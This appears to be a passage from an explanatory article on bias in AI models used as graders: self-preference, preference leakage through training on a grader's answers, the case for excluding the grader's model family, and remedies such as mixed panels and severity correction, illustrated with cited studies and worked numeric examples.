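Goel and colleagues found that graders gave higher marks to candidates more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and mark. Some of the higher marks are deserved, since accurate candidates tend to resemble accurate graders. After they controlled for the candidates' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. It was weakest for Llama 3.3 70B and generally stronger for small graders.

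In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. When the questions were in multiple-choice form, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

These results do not necessarily show favouritism in the usual sense. Goel and colleagues measured similarity on the same questions that the graders marked. A grader that accepts answers matching its own will give higher marks to models that often agree with it, as in the syrup example. Goel and colleagues also note that they have shown only a correlation. Proving that similarity raises marks would require making a candidate less similar to the grader without making it less capable.

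Shared mistakes also cannot explain every form of favouritism. When two answers to the statin question contain the same facts and differ only in structure or tone, a grader's false beliefs affect both equally. Shared mistakes best explain favouritism in judgements of accuracy, and an evaluator can test this explanation by giving the grader a correct reference answer. If the favouritism disappears, shared mistakes were probably the reason.

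### Training on a grader's answers

Suppose a company trains a clinical assistant on thousands of answers written by a GPT model, and an evaluator then uses GPT to grade the assistant. GPT may favour it because it has learned to write like GPT, even though another company developed it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage. It involves three models: a generator that writes training data, a student that learns from the data, and a grader that marks the student. Leakage can occur when the grader is related to the generator in one of three ways:

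- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because its developer built it from the other or trained it on the other's answers.
- They belong to the same family.

#### The training experiment

Li and colleagues gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each model's answers. They started from versions that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so that data from another model at that stage would not affect the results. Copies in the same comparison had identical pretraining (the initial training on a very large collection of text) and differed only in which model's answers they were trained on.

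GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the students' answers on two sets of general questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For each pair of teachers, Li and colleagues calculated how much better each student did when its own teacher was the grader:

**leakage score = average over both students of (win rate under own teacher − average win rate) ÷ average win rate**

A student's average win rate here is the average of its win rates when each of the two teachers grades. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o grades and 40% when Gemini grades. Its average is 50%, so its part of the score is (60 − 50) ÷ 50 = 20%. Without ties, Gemini's student wins 60% of the time when Gemini grades and 40% when GPT-4o grades, so its part is also 20%, and so is the leakage score. For evenly matched students, the score is about equal to the difference between a student's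 win rates under the two graders.

| Teachers, also the graders | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large for the pairs that include Gemini and almost absent for GPT-4o and Llama, possibly because GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and so judge each other's students in much the same way. Each score compares only two graders, so it cannot show which one is biased. The large scores could arise because Gemini favours its own students while the other two graders judge fairly.

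#### How close the relationship has to be

Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between teacher and grader, using Mistral students and the GPT–Gemini pair:

| Relationship between teacher and grader | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the grader's answers, using the same prompts for the new student | 19.3% |
| Teacher trained on the grader's answers, using different prompts for the new student | 22.3% |
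| Same family and generation (for example, GPT-4o as teacher and GPT-4 Turbo as grader) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation (for example, GPT-4o as teacher and GPT-3.5 Turbo as grader) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers produced the training data for a new Mistral model. The new model was never trained directly on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers, but the leakage was nearly as strong. An evaluator who checked only a candidate's direct training data could therefore miss the connection.

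Leakage was much weaker when the teacher and grader's only connection was belonging to the same model family. The drop for older graders is consistent with a family's preferences changing between generations. It could also mean that GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro were less consistent graders, since random verdicts would bring the score closer to zero.

The type of training also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained students on the grader's choices between pairs of answers, rather than on answers the grader had written, the leakage score was only 5.2%. When they put a few of the grader's answers in the student's prompt without training the student, the score was −2.7%. Students therefore seem to gain favour mainly by learning to write like the grader. When the training data mixed the grader's answers with human-written data or other models' answers, leakage increased with the grader's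 share, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

#### What students learn

To find out what the graders were responding to, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. They repeated the grading with Gemini 2.0 because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. For the GPT–Gemini pair, removing the original style reduced leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. For the Llama–Gemini pair, the same changes reduced it from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Style and formatting evidently explain part of the leakage, but rewriting can also introduce the rewriter's own habits or change an answer's quality.

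When asked to identify their students' answers, the graders did no better than guessing. The answers did contain clear traces of the teachers, because a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The graders still favoured their own students' answers, which is further evidence that a grader can favour related models without recognising them.

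Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming. When a question has a definite answer, a familiar style cannot easily lead a grader to accept a wrong one.

Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on a real leaderboard. Three open Vicuna models, trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 was the grader, than in a ranking based on people's votes. Three models are too few to show that leakage was the reason, and the two rankings also use different questions.

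### Does shared pretraining have the same effect?

Li and colleagues show that training a model on a grader's answers can raise the marks that grader gives it. Their experiment cannot test whether learning from the same books and websites also makes two models favour each other, because the student models they compared had the same pretraining.

Related commercial models share more than pretraining data. Their developer may use the same architecture, instructions for human raters and methods for teaching the models how to answer, and may train one model on another's output. Any of these could lead the models to favour similar answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, from different developers, strongly favoured each other's image captions. It could not determine whether shared data or similar architecture was the cause, because the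 developers do not disclose enough about their models.

Outside observers cannot tell from verdicts alone why two models agree. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models may agree because they reached the same conclusion independently, because both saw the test questions during training, or because they inherited the same habits. To isolate the effect of pretraining, a researcher could train several models from scratch on different collections of text, give them all the same later training, and see whether graders favour candidates with the same pretraining. This would be expensive at the scale of current frontier models.

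#### If nearly all models share much of the web

If most models learned from largely the same web pages and therefore have similar preferences, this would have little effect on a comparison between models, because every candidate would benefit about equally. It would matter more in a comparison with people's writing, such as the one Żatuchin reanalysed. Shared training data could explain family preference only if models in the same family shared more of it, or learned more similar things from it, than unrelated models do.

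Shared mistakes do not affect all candidates equally. If an error is common on the web and most models learned it, almost any grader will mark down a candidate that avoids it, so choosing a grader from another family may not help.

There is evidence that models from different families make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of graders from different developers were about as correlated as those of graders from the same developer. Among Kohli's nine graders, the difference was also small.

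A strong grader makes fewer mistakes, so it may do less damage overall even if many other models share its remaining errors. Those errors are harder to find, however, because a second strong grader is likely to make them too.

A model's family name is an imperfect guide to what it has in common with a grader. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, through similar data or training on each other's answers, and they say it is still unclear how to measure this. Models in the same family may still share more than models from different families, but leaving out the grader's family does not remove a model from another company that learned from the grader's answers.

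## The argument for leaving the grader's family out

Suppose the ninth model that grades the statin answers comes from OpenAI. Same-family exclusion would drop GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra and rank only the other six candidates. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. The grader may give its family more credit than the answers deserve.
2. With one grader and no reference labels, the evaluator cannot measure that credit and subtract it.
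3. The credit can be as large as the gaps between candidates that the evaluator wants to report.
4. Removing the family removes the error and leaves the other comparisons intact.

The argument for exclusion needs only the word "may" in its first premise. Nobody knows how much this grader favours its own family, and the amount could be large enough to change the ranking, which is reason enough to leave the family out. A stronger premise, that the grader does favour its family, would require evidence about this grader on this task.

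The cautious version of the argument also seems to justify dropping candidates that write long answers, since graders reward length to an unknown degree, yet nobody drops them. One difference is that an evaluator can count words and adjust for length using a single grader's marks. Another is that the evaluator creates the family problem by choosing the grader, and knows in advance which candidates that choice might help.

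### Whether the grader favours its family

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from graders judging their own answers, such as the average advantage of 1.22 places that Ansari and colleagues found. A ninth model has only relatives among the models being compared. Awuni and colleagues found gains of 3.4 to 8.4 points for relatives, but they studied older open models.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used one closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide whether other models' responses were safe, and another, GPT-4o, to check a sample of 150 verdicts. Both graders called 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini grader called 26% safe and GPT-4o called 18% safe. This 8-point gap is only weak evidence of family preference, because it amounts to fewer than 12 responses in a sample of this size.

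*GDPval* also reports that its grader, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with human experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Lower agreement does not show whether the grader favored that work or undervalued it. Capable models' work is also harder to judge, which could also explain the lower agreement. However, the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on work by other developers' models.

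The best objection to leaving the family out is that its models may deserve their high marks. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models on about 450 transcripts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which belong to other families, scored them 0.39 and 0.35 points higher. An evaluator who saw only the first figure might have wrongly suspected bias.

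Roytburg and colleagues, who used other models' losing answers as a control, add a less direct reason to doubt that graders strongly favour models from their own family. If they did, removing those models from the control should have made self-preference look larger, but it made only a marginal difference.

These results contradict the strong version as a general rule, but not the cautious one, because graders differ so much. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study of answers to global health questions, calculated how the odds of a higher rating changed when an answer came from the rater's own family. The odds ratio was 1.66 for Gemini, 1.23 for GPT-5, 1.05 for GPT-oss and 0.79 for MedGemma, where 1 means no difference. Gemini and MedGemma both come from Google, yet their odds ratios are on opposite sides of 1.

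The largest ratio, 2.65, was for people rating answers by other people. This is a reason to be cautious about human reference labels when a field includes human answers, but a field made up only of models has no answers from the human raters' own group.

### Whether one grader is enough to measure the bias

If a grader gives a model from its own family 74 points, the answers may deserve 74, or they may deserve 70 and have received 4 extra. Both possibilities produce the same marks, so grading more questions with the same grader cannot distinguish them.

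Adding a second grader can help show whether a grader favours its own family. *Skewed Score* (2025) describes a regression that adjusts for each grader's strictness and each candidate's quality, then shows whether a grader scores a model from its own family differently from other models. In the child-safety benchmark, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues fitted a similar regression to 7,489 verdicts by three graders and found modest leniency towards the graders' own families.

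*VoxMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory in audio models, had a Gemini model grade 11,978 answers from fifteen candidates, three of them Gemini models, and then had GPT-5.6 Luna grade the same answers. The Gemini grader's scores were 0.13 percentage points lower than Luna's for Gemini candidates and 1.00 point lower for the rest. Relative to Luna, it therefore favoured its own family by about 0.88 points (the rounded figures give 0.87).

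So the second premise is true as worded, but an evaluator can often avoid the problem by paying for another grader, which weakens the case for exclusion considerably. Still, comparing the two graders only shows how they differ, and the second may have relatives among the models being compared or preferences of its own. If it favours a rival of the first grader's family, the first grader will look biased even when it is fair.

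There may also be too little data to detect self-preference. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, used GPT-4o mini to grade models including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the second grader because none of the graded models were from Anthropic. The comparison found no self-preference, but it included only four OpenAI systems and could easily have missed some.

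Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, had the same difficulty with a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponed exams. GPT-5.4 graded seven models on 43 questions and ranked itself first, 0.067 points ahead on a 2-point scale. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 397B, neither of which had a model from its own family among the seven, also ranked it first. But scores varied by about 0.08 points between runs, so Farinas and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference.

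An evaluator cannot correct for a grader's bias toward its own family by using a figure from another study, even one about the same developer. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), models marked proofs from the USA Mathematical Olympiad that people had already marked. Two of the graders, o4-mini and o3-mini, were OpenAI models. Relative to the human marks, o4-mini gave OpenAI's answers 41.3% more points than other models' answers, while o3-mini gave them 3.7% fewer. Both graders had the marking scheme and a verified solution.

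### Whether the bias is large enough to matter

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a bias larger than the gap at the top of their leaderboard. They took the first message from 178 real sessions on a platform for scientific work and had nine models carry out each request. Three graders then marked all 1,602 results from 0 to 10 without being told which model had produced each one. Two of the graders, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models.

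Sol finished first with an average of 8.04, ahead of Claude Opus 5, but only because of its own marks:

| Grader | Mark for GPT-5.6 Sol | Mark for Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.20 | 8.29 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.62 |

To estimate self-preference, Brueckner and colleagues compared how far each grader placed itself above the other models with how far its fellow graders placed it above them:

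**excess credit = (mark for itself − its average mark for the others) − (the same difference according to the other graders)**

Sol scored itself 2.85 points higher than the other eight models on average, while the other two graders scored it 2.02 points higher. The 0.83-point difference is about twice the 0.42-point gap between first and second place. For Grok, the same difference was only 0.11 points.

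Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from its own family, second of the nine, while the other two graders ranked it fourth. If Sol had been the only grader, OpenAI would have taken the first two places. Brueckner and colleagues cannot tell whether Sol favoured Luna because the two are related or judged its quality differently for other reasons, and they call Luna's combined ranking the least trustworthy number in the study.

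Self-preference mattered less than the comparison with the gap suggests. Sol was one of three graders, so the 0.83 extra points it gave itself raised its average by only 0.28. Without them, Sol would have scored 7.76 and still finished ahead of Opus. Sol's low mark for Opus, 1.82 points below the other graders' average, also helped put Sol first. Strictness alone does not explain that mark, because Sol graded the other seven models only about 0.9 points lower than the other graders did.

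*EduIllustrate* (2026) found an even larger disagreement when two graders marked illustrated explanations of the same 20 problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave its own explanations 88.8% and GPT-5's about 61%. GPT-5 gave its own 81.8% and Gemini's 79.6%. Each model scored its own explanations higher, so which of the two ranks first depends on which one grades.

One could object that such cases are exceptions, since rankings often change little when the grader changes. In *GAUGE* (2026), which tests agents in conversations with simulated users, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a 7-point scale, compared with GPT-5.5. The correlation between rankings was still 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order.

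A high correlation for a whole ranking says little about who comes first, though. For *n* candidates without ties, the usual rank correlation is:

**ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in place) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))**

If the top two of nine candidates swap places and the others keep theirs, the squared differences in rank sum to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 720 = 0.98. The three K-Bench graders also agreed closely on the overall order but disagreed about the winner.

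In other checks, leaving out related graders did not change which models led. *PremiseSQL* (2026), which tests whether models notice faulty assumptions in database questions, used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as both graders and candidates. The leading models stayed the same when neither graded its own family. In *Re-Search* (2026), a questioning game about research papers, three graders each rated their own families 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other two graders did, but leaving out the related grader did not change the order of the models.

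*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents act safely, replaced each related grader on its panel with DeepSeek V4 Pro and regraded 250 samples per model. The share of results judged safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, and all four confidence intervals included zero. But the argument for exclusion concerns a single grader, whose bias reaches the final score in full, while in these three evaluations other graders diluted the bias.

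*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) is a better test of that case. It compares twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, on questions from Japanese financial exams. GPT-5.1 was the only grader for the main results and marked the written answers against answer keys. On one run, it gave Claude Fable 5 95.3% and Astra 93.8%. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded the answers, Fable got 95.1% and Astra 94.6%, so each grader, if anything, favored the other's family. The ranking of all twelve models stayed the same.

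Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on the gap between the candidates' scores. In JFinBench, 12 points separate the best closed model from the best open-weight one. A bias of one or two points could not close a gap that large, so exclusion is hard to justify there. In one of VoxMem's tests, the three strongest candidates are within 0.9 points of each other, and the measured family bias is 0.88. *VoxMem* advises readers not to treat their order as meaningful. Exclusion is easiest to justify when the evaluator wants to name a winner among models with such close scores.

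### Whether removing the family removes the error

In an invented example, a grader scores four candidates. It belongs to the same family as A1 and gives that model 4 extra points. Another company trained Y on A1's answers, and the grader gives Y 2 extra points because Y writes like A1.

| Candidate | True score | Grader's score | True place | Place according to the grader | Place without A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
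| X | 72 | 72 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A1 | 70 | 74 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Z | 68 | 68 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Y | 67 | 69 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Removing A1 corrects the top of the table by putting X first, but Y still ranks above Z even though Y's answers are worse. The grader favours Y because of Y's training data, a connection that isn't apparent from Y's name.

Removing A1 does not reduce the share of pairs that the grader ranks wrongly. The four candidates form six pairs, and the grader got two of them wrong (A1 over X, and Y over Z). Without A1, it gets one of three pairs wrong, which is still a third. The removal helps an evaluator who wants to name the best model, but not one who wants to choose between Y and Z.

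Removing Y as well would leave X and Z in the right order, but the evaluator has to know how Y was trained, and can take this into account when the developer discloses it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a test of an AI dental hygiene coach, lists separately whether each grader is related to the coach's underlying model and whether it is related to the training data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is related only to the training data. For most commercial models, people outside the company cannot find out whether a grader is related to the training data.

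A grader can also misjudge candidates unrelated to it. If Sol had been the only grader in K-Bench, dropping Sol and Luna would not have raised Sol's unusually low mark for Opus, and that mark would still have counted when Opus was compared with Grok 4.5 and the other remaining models. Exclusion does not change the accuracy of the remaining comparisons, so the fourth premise is true only if it means that exclusion removes the credit given to known relatives.

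If the grader ranks all eight statin answers at once and places its own family's answers too high, it places some competitors too low, mostly those of similar quality. Deleting the family from the published table wouldn't correct those competitors' average ranks, so the evaluator has to remove the family's answers before grading, or at least renumber each ranking without them before averaging.

### What exclusion costs

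The excluded family gets no result, even though it may include the strongest candidate, as Claude Opus 5 appears to be in the statin case. If the grader were a Claude model, Opus and Claude Sonnet 5 would be left out, and GPT-5.6 Terra would probably come first. A report would then be wrong to call Terra the best model for clinical questions, because it would only be the best of the six models compared. Readers who see a headline or a chart may miss the difference.

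Excluding the grader's family also discards comparisons that the grader got right. In the invented field, A1 is better than Z and Y, and the grader ranked it above both. Exclusion would remove the grader's wrong comparison of A1 with X, but a hospital choosing between A1 and Z would lose a correct one.

The rule also lets the evaluator influence which models are compared, because choosing a GPT grader, for example, removes OpenAI's models. A company testing its own product could pick its strongest rival's model as the grader, then cite fairness as the reason for leaving that rival out. Evaluators who plan to exclude a family should choose the grader before they see any results and publish the reason for their choice.

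Some evaluations cannot exclude the grader's family. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in several generations of Gemini models, so excluding the family would have left no models to compare. If the grader favoured all of them equally, their ranking would not change, so the relevant risk was that it would favour its own generation. But it rated that generation as slightly more sycophantic than the others.

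### Flagged scores and graders from outside the field

Instead of removing A1, the evaluator could report its score without a rank and note that a related model graded it. Readers would then learn roughly how A1 did and could see that it is far ahead of a weak candidate. But they could also compare A1's 74 with X's 72 and conclude that A1 won. The note works best with an estimate of how large the bias might be, which a single grader cannot supply.

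A flag can also apply to a comparison instead of a candidate. Brueckner and colleagues kept Sol in their table but described the top of the ranking as unresolved. This is more informative than dropping Sol, because the two models' lead over most of the field did not depend on Sol's marks.

The evaluator could also choose a grader from a family with no models in the comparison, which keeps every candidate and needs no flag. Farinas and colleagues could have done this from the start, since they later used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.5 397B as outside graders. In the statin case, though, an outside grader might be weaker at spotting medical errors. An outside grader that learned from A1's answers may also favour A1 and Y without belonging to either one's family.

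Excluding the grader's family makes most sense when the only sufficiently accurate grader is from the same family as some of the models being compared, and the evaluator does not need results for those models. If a suitable grader from another family is available, there is little reason to exclude any models.

### Models that wrote the questions or the rubric

A model that drafts the rubric or writes the questions can also tilt an evaluation towards other models in its family. Its questions can cover only what it has learned, and other models in its family have probably learned the same things. The evaluation therefore can't measure knowledge that a candidate has but the question writer lacks.

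Bias in the questions or criteria is harder to detect than bias in the grader. Every verdict can be correct, so a second grader would not reveal it. The evaluator would need to repeat the comparison with questions or criteria written by people or by an unrelated model, and see whether the ranking changed.

The cautious argument implies that these models should be excluded too, but excluding every model involved could leave few or none to compare. For JFinBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed the exam papers, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the software that turned them into test questions, and GPT-5.1 graded the answers. Excluding all three families would remove every closed model and leave only the nine with downloadable weights.

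Exclusion would be an overreaction here, because neither Gemini nor Claude chose the questions. Human experts wrote the exams, and one of the researchers, a native speaker of Japanese, compared all 321 questions with the original pages. The case for exclusion is stronger when a model invents the questions or decides what counts as a good answer.

An evaluator who needs models for all three jobs, and plans to leave out their families, could take them all from one family so that only that family is excluded. But any outside model trained on that family's answers, like Y in the invented field, could then benefit three times, once from each job.

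### What benchmarks do in practice

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a method for testing models on particular applications, says the grader should come from a different family than the candidates whenever an evaluation compares vendors. Its own chatbot test uses a grader from the same family as one of the candidates, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Published examples of evaluators leaving out a grader's whole family are hard to find. More often, they leave out only the grader itself. Yang and colleagues did this when they used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score answers from 20 other models. They chose these two graders because their scores were stable and agreed well with each other. But the 20 models included Gemma 3 models, which are also made by Google, so Gemini's scores could still have been biased towards related models. Brueckner and colleagues recommend that future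 editions of K-Bench either keep the models being tested off the grading panel or add enough neutral graders to outvote them.

Another common rule keeps every candidate but restricts which answers each grader can score. In *Enginuity* (2026), a benchmark of engineering diagrams, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 grade each other's answers but never their own, and both grade the remaining candidates. The stated aim is to prevent self-serving bias without relying on a third model as grader. *CoEval* (2026) also prevents graders from scoring models in their own family. Both designs need more than one grader, so differences in strictness between graders can distort the ranking.

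Many evaluators include the graders and other models from their families among the candidates, then check whether this affected the results. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in a crisis, had good reason to check. Its three graders came from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and 11 of its 25 candidates shared a family with one of them. The top-ranked model, Muse Spark 1.2, is from Meta, whose grader was the most lenient of the three. Google's models might have had a second advantage because Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted the rubric.

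Simply removing the Meta grader and recalculating Muse Spark's score would have been misleading. A candidate needed a majority of the three graders, and with two graders a majority means both, so every model's score falls when one grader is removed. *DistressBench* therefore measured the usual fall for each grader removed, using the 14 candidates unrelated to any grader. It then checked whether the scores of related candidates fell further.

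No model, including Muse Spark, differed from the expected fall by a meaningful amount. The Anthropic models were within 0.002 of it and the Google models within 0.004. Strict exclusion would have removed 11 models, including the leader, to prevent a bias that this check did not find. But the check does not cover the rubric, because the remaining graders still used the criteria that Gemini had drafted.

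## Ways to keep every model in the comparison

An evaluator who wants results for every model can use several graders, restrict which answers each one marks, correct the marks statistically, or have people settle the close cases. An invented example shows what some of these methods can fix. Graders from families A, B and C mark one candidate from each of their families and a fourth, D, whose family has no grader. All four candidates deserve 70 points. The graders are as strict as in the earlier worked example (A marks at the right level, B 5 points too low and C 5 points too high), and each adds 4 points for its own family (in bold):

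| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | Candidate D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | **74** | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Grader B | 65 | **69** | 65 | 65 |
| Grader C | 75 | 75 | **79** | 75 |
| Average of all three graders | 71.33 | 71.33 | 71.33 | 70 |
| Average without the family's own grader | 70 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 70 |
| Average after correcting for severity | 71.33 | 71.33 | 71.33 | 70 |
| Both corrections together | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

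The four candidates are equally good, but only the last row gives them the same score.

### Mixed panels

A mixed panel averages the marks of graders from different families. This spreads each 4-point bonus over three graders, so A, B and C still finish 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 points ahead of D. With nine graders from nine families, the lead would be 0.44 points. In K-Bench, averaging shrank GPT-5.6 Sol's excess credit in the same way, from 0.83 points to 0.28.

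A, B and C tie only because their graders are equally biased. Real graders are biased by different amounts. In the statin case, they ranked their own answers between 0.32 and 2.94 places higher than the other graders did, so an average would still help some families more than others.

Majority voting on yes/no criteria limits a biased grader differently. On a panel of three, one grader's verdict matters only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the criteria, the biased grader can change at most 10% of the verdicts. But those are the borderline verdicts, and they may determine which of two similar candidates scores higher.

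*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed mixed panels when most evaluators relied on GPT-4 alone. Its panel had three smaller models: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Command R, which comes from the researchers' own company, Cohere. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, the panel's kappa with human annotators was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set to 0.73, so much of that gap came from the prompt. The panel's ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's users, compared with 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.88 for Haiku or GPT-3.5 alone.

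To look for favouritism, Verga and colleagues used two sets of questions that take several searches to answer, and compared each grader's accuracy scores for the candidates with human annotators' scores. On one set, models that were both graders and candidates scored themselves more generously than any other grader did. The panel's errors varied the least from candidate to candidate, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. At 2024 prices, the panel cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo, but only because its members were small, and using three frontier graders would cost about three times as much as using one.

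On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five graders from different families reduced self-preference.

Averaging graders' marks works best when their biases point in different directions. In the *CoEval* framework, a pool of models writes, answers and grades questions for a particular application. In one of its tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to give longer answers lower marks (a correlation of −0.18), while the small model SmolLM2 tended to give them higher marks (+0.23). The panel had four graders, and the correlation for their average was 0.01.

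Combining several graders does not remove a preference that most of them share. Four of the five graders that Soumik tested, from Google, Anthropic and Meta, strongly preferred answers with markdown, so a panel with one grader from each company would still reward formatting. Graders also share many of their mistakes, which is why Kohli's nine models counted as only about two independent votes.

Adding weak graders can make a panel less reliable. In *CoEval*, a standard measure of reliability was 0.70 for the two graders that agreed most. It fell to 0.45 with a third grader and to 0.40 with a fourth.

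### Keeping graders away from their own family

*CoEval* can also score each candidate by averaging the marks from graders outside that candidate's family. The scores then exclude any bonus that graders give to models from their own family, however large.

However, differences in the graders' severity no longer cancel out. In the invented example, B's score comes from graders A and C, and (70 + 75) ÷ 2 = 72.5. C's score comes from graders A and B, and (70 + 65) ÷ 2 = 67.5. B finishes 5 points ahead of C, although they are equally good, because B avoids the strictest grader and C avoids the most lenient one. The plain average put A, B and C level, so for these three the remedy distorts the comparison more than the favouritism did.

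The size of this error depends on the number of graders, *n*. For two equally good candidates that each lose one grader:

**gap = difference in severity between the two dropped graders ÷ (*n* − 1)**

In the example this is 10 ÷ 2 = 5 points. With nine graders it would be 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25.

The evaluator can solve the problem by correcting for each grader's severity before dropping the related graders. The three graders' marks for candidate D (70, 65 and 75) show how much to add to or subtract from each grader's marks, and every candidate then scores 70. One shared candidate is enough here because the invented marks contain no noise. In practice the evaluator needs many answers that all the graders have marked and that come from models outside all the graders' families.

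When *CoEval* dropped related graders, no score moved by more than 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale, and no ranking changed. But this was an easy test, with three candidates. Two of them, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, came from OpenAI, so both lost the same grader. The third, Llama 3.2 3B, trailed the next model by 0.078 on factual questions and by 0.185 on drug interactions, which was too far behind for such small shifts to change its rank.

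*CoEval* sometimes let a model grade answers from its own family. In three case studies with 40 questions each, GPT-4o mini was both a candidate and one of three graders. After a correction for its severity as a grader, the estimated bonus it gave its own answers was +0.04 on clinical reasoning and −0.04 on both legal analysis and drug interactions. These estimates are not evidence of consistent favouritism, but a bonus of 0.04 would be larger than the 0.009 gap between the top two models on clinical reasoning.

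### Rescoring without the family's grader

An evaluator who has saved each grader's verdicts can also use the same rule to check a finished evaluation. *DistressBench* used this check and found no advantage for any grader's family. Its rankings of 25 models before and after rescoring correlated at 0.945, and no model moved more than five places.

The voting rule, not favouritism, explains the largest moves, because the two remaining graders must both accept a criterion. Suppose that graders L, M and S vote on 100 criteria, with these invented results:

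| Graders that accept the criterion | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| All three | 60 |
| L and M only | 8 |
| L and S only | 5 |
| M and S only | 2 |
| One or none | 25 |

The full panel passes 75 criteria. Without L, only the 62 that both M and S accept pass. Without M the total is 65, and without S it is 68. Each drop equals the number of criteria that passed two to one with the removed grader voting to accept. A lenient grader casts such votes more often, so removing it lowers the candidate's total more.

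In *DistressBench*, removing Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient grader, lowered the scores of models with no relative on the panel by an average of 0.076. Removing Claude Opus 4.8 lowered them by 0.061, and removing Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered them by 0.023. These differences are large enough to change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Gemini 3.7 Flash by 0.716 to 0.689 on the original leaderboard but lost by 0.653 to 0.670 when each was scored without its own family's grader, because removing the Claude grader lowers scores more than removing the Gemini grader.

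Using a single average loss for all three removals would also be misleading. That average is 0.053, and Google's models lost only about 0.02, so Google's grader would seem to have been unusually hard on them. But the average loss from removing Google's grader is 0.023, so their loss was normal.

Muse Spark 1.2's score fell by 0.069 without the Meta grader, slightly less than the normal 0.076, so there is no sign that this grader favoured it. Maverick's score fell by 0.029 less than normal, which suggests that it marked its own answers more harshly than the other two graders did. However, a leading model whose answers clearly meet most criteria may have fewer two-to-one votes to lose. Muse Spark 1.2's normal fall could therefore be below 0.076, and the grader could still have favoured it slightly.

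### Correcting for severity

*GIM*, a benchmark of 820 problems from Meta, estimates how lenient each grader is and subtracts it. Its statistical model is:

**y = a × (θ − b) + γ + ε**

Here y is a grader's score for an answer, converted to log odds so that 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes 1. The candidate's ability is θ, the problem's difficulty is b, and a measures how sharply the problem separates strong candidates from weak ones. The grader's leniency is γ, and ε is noise.

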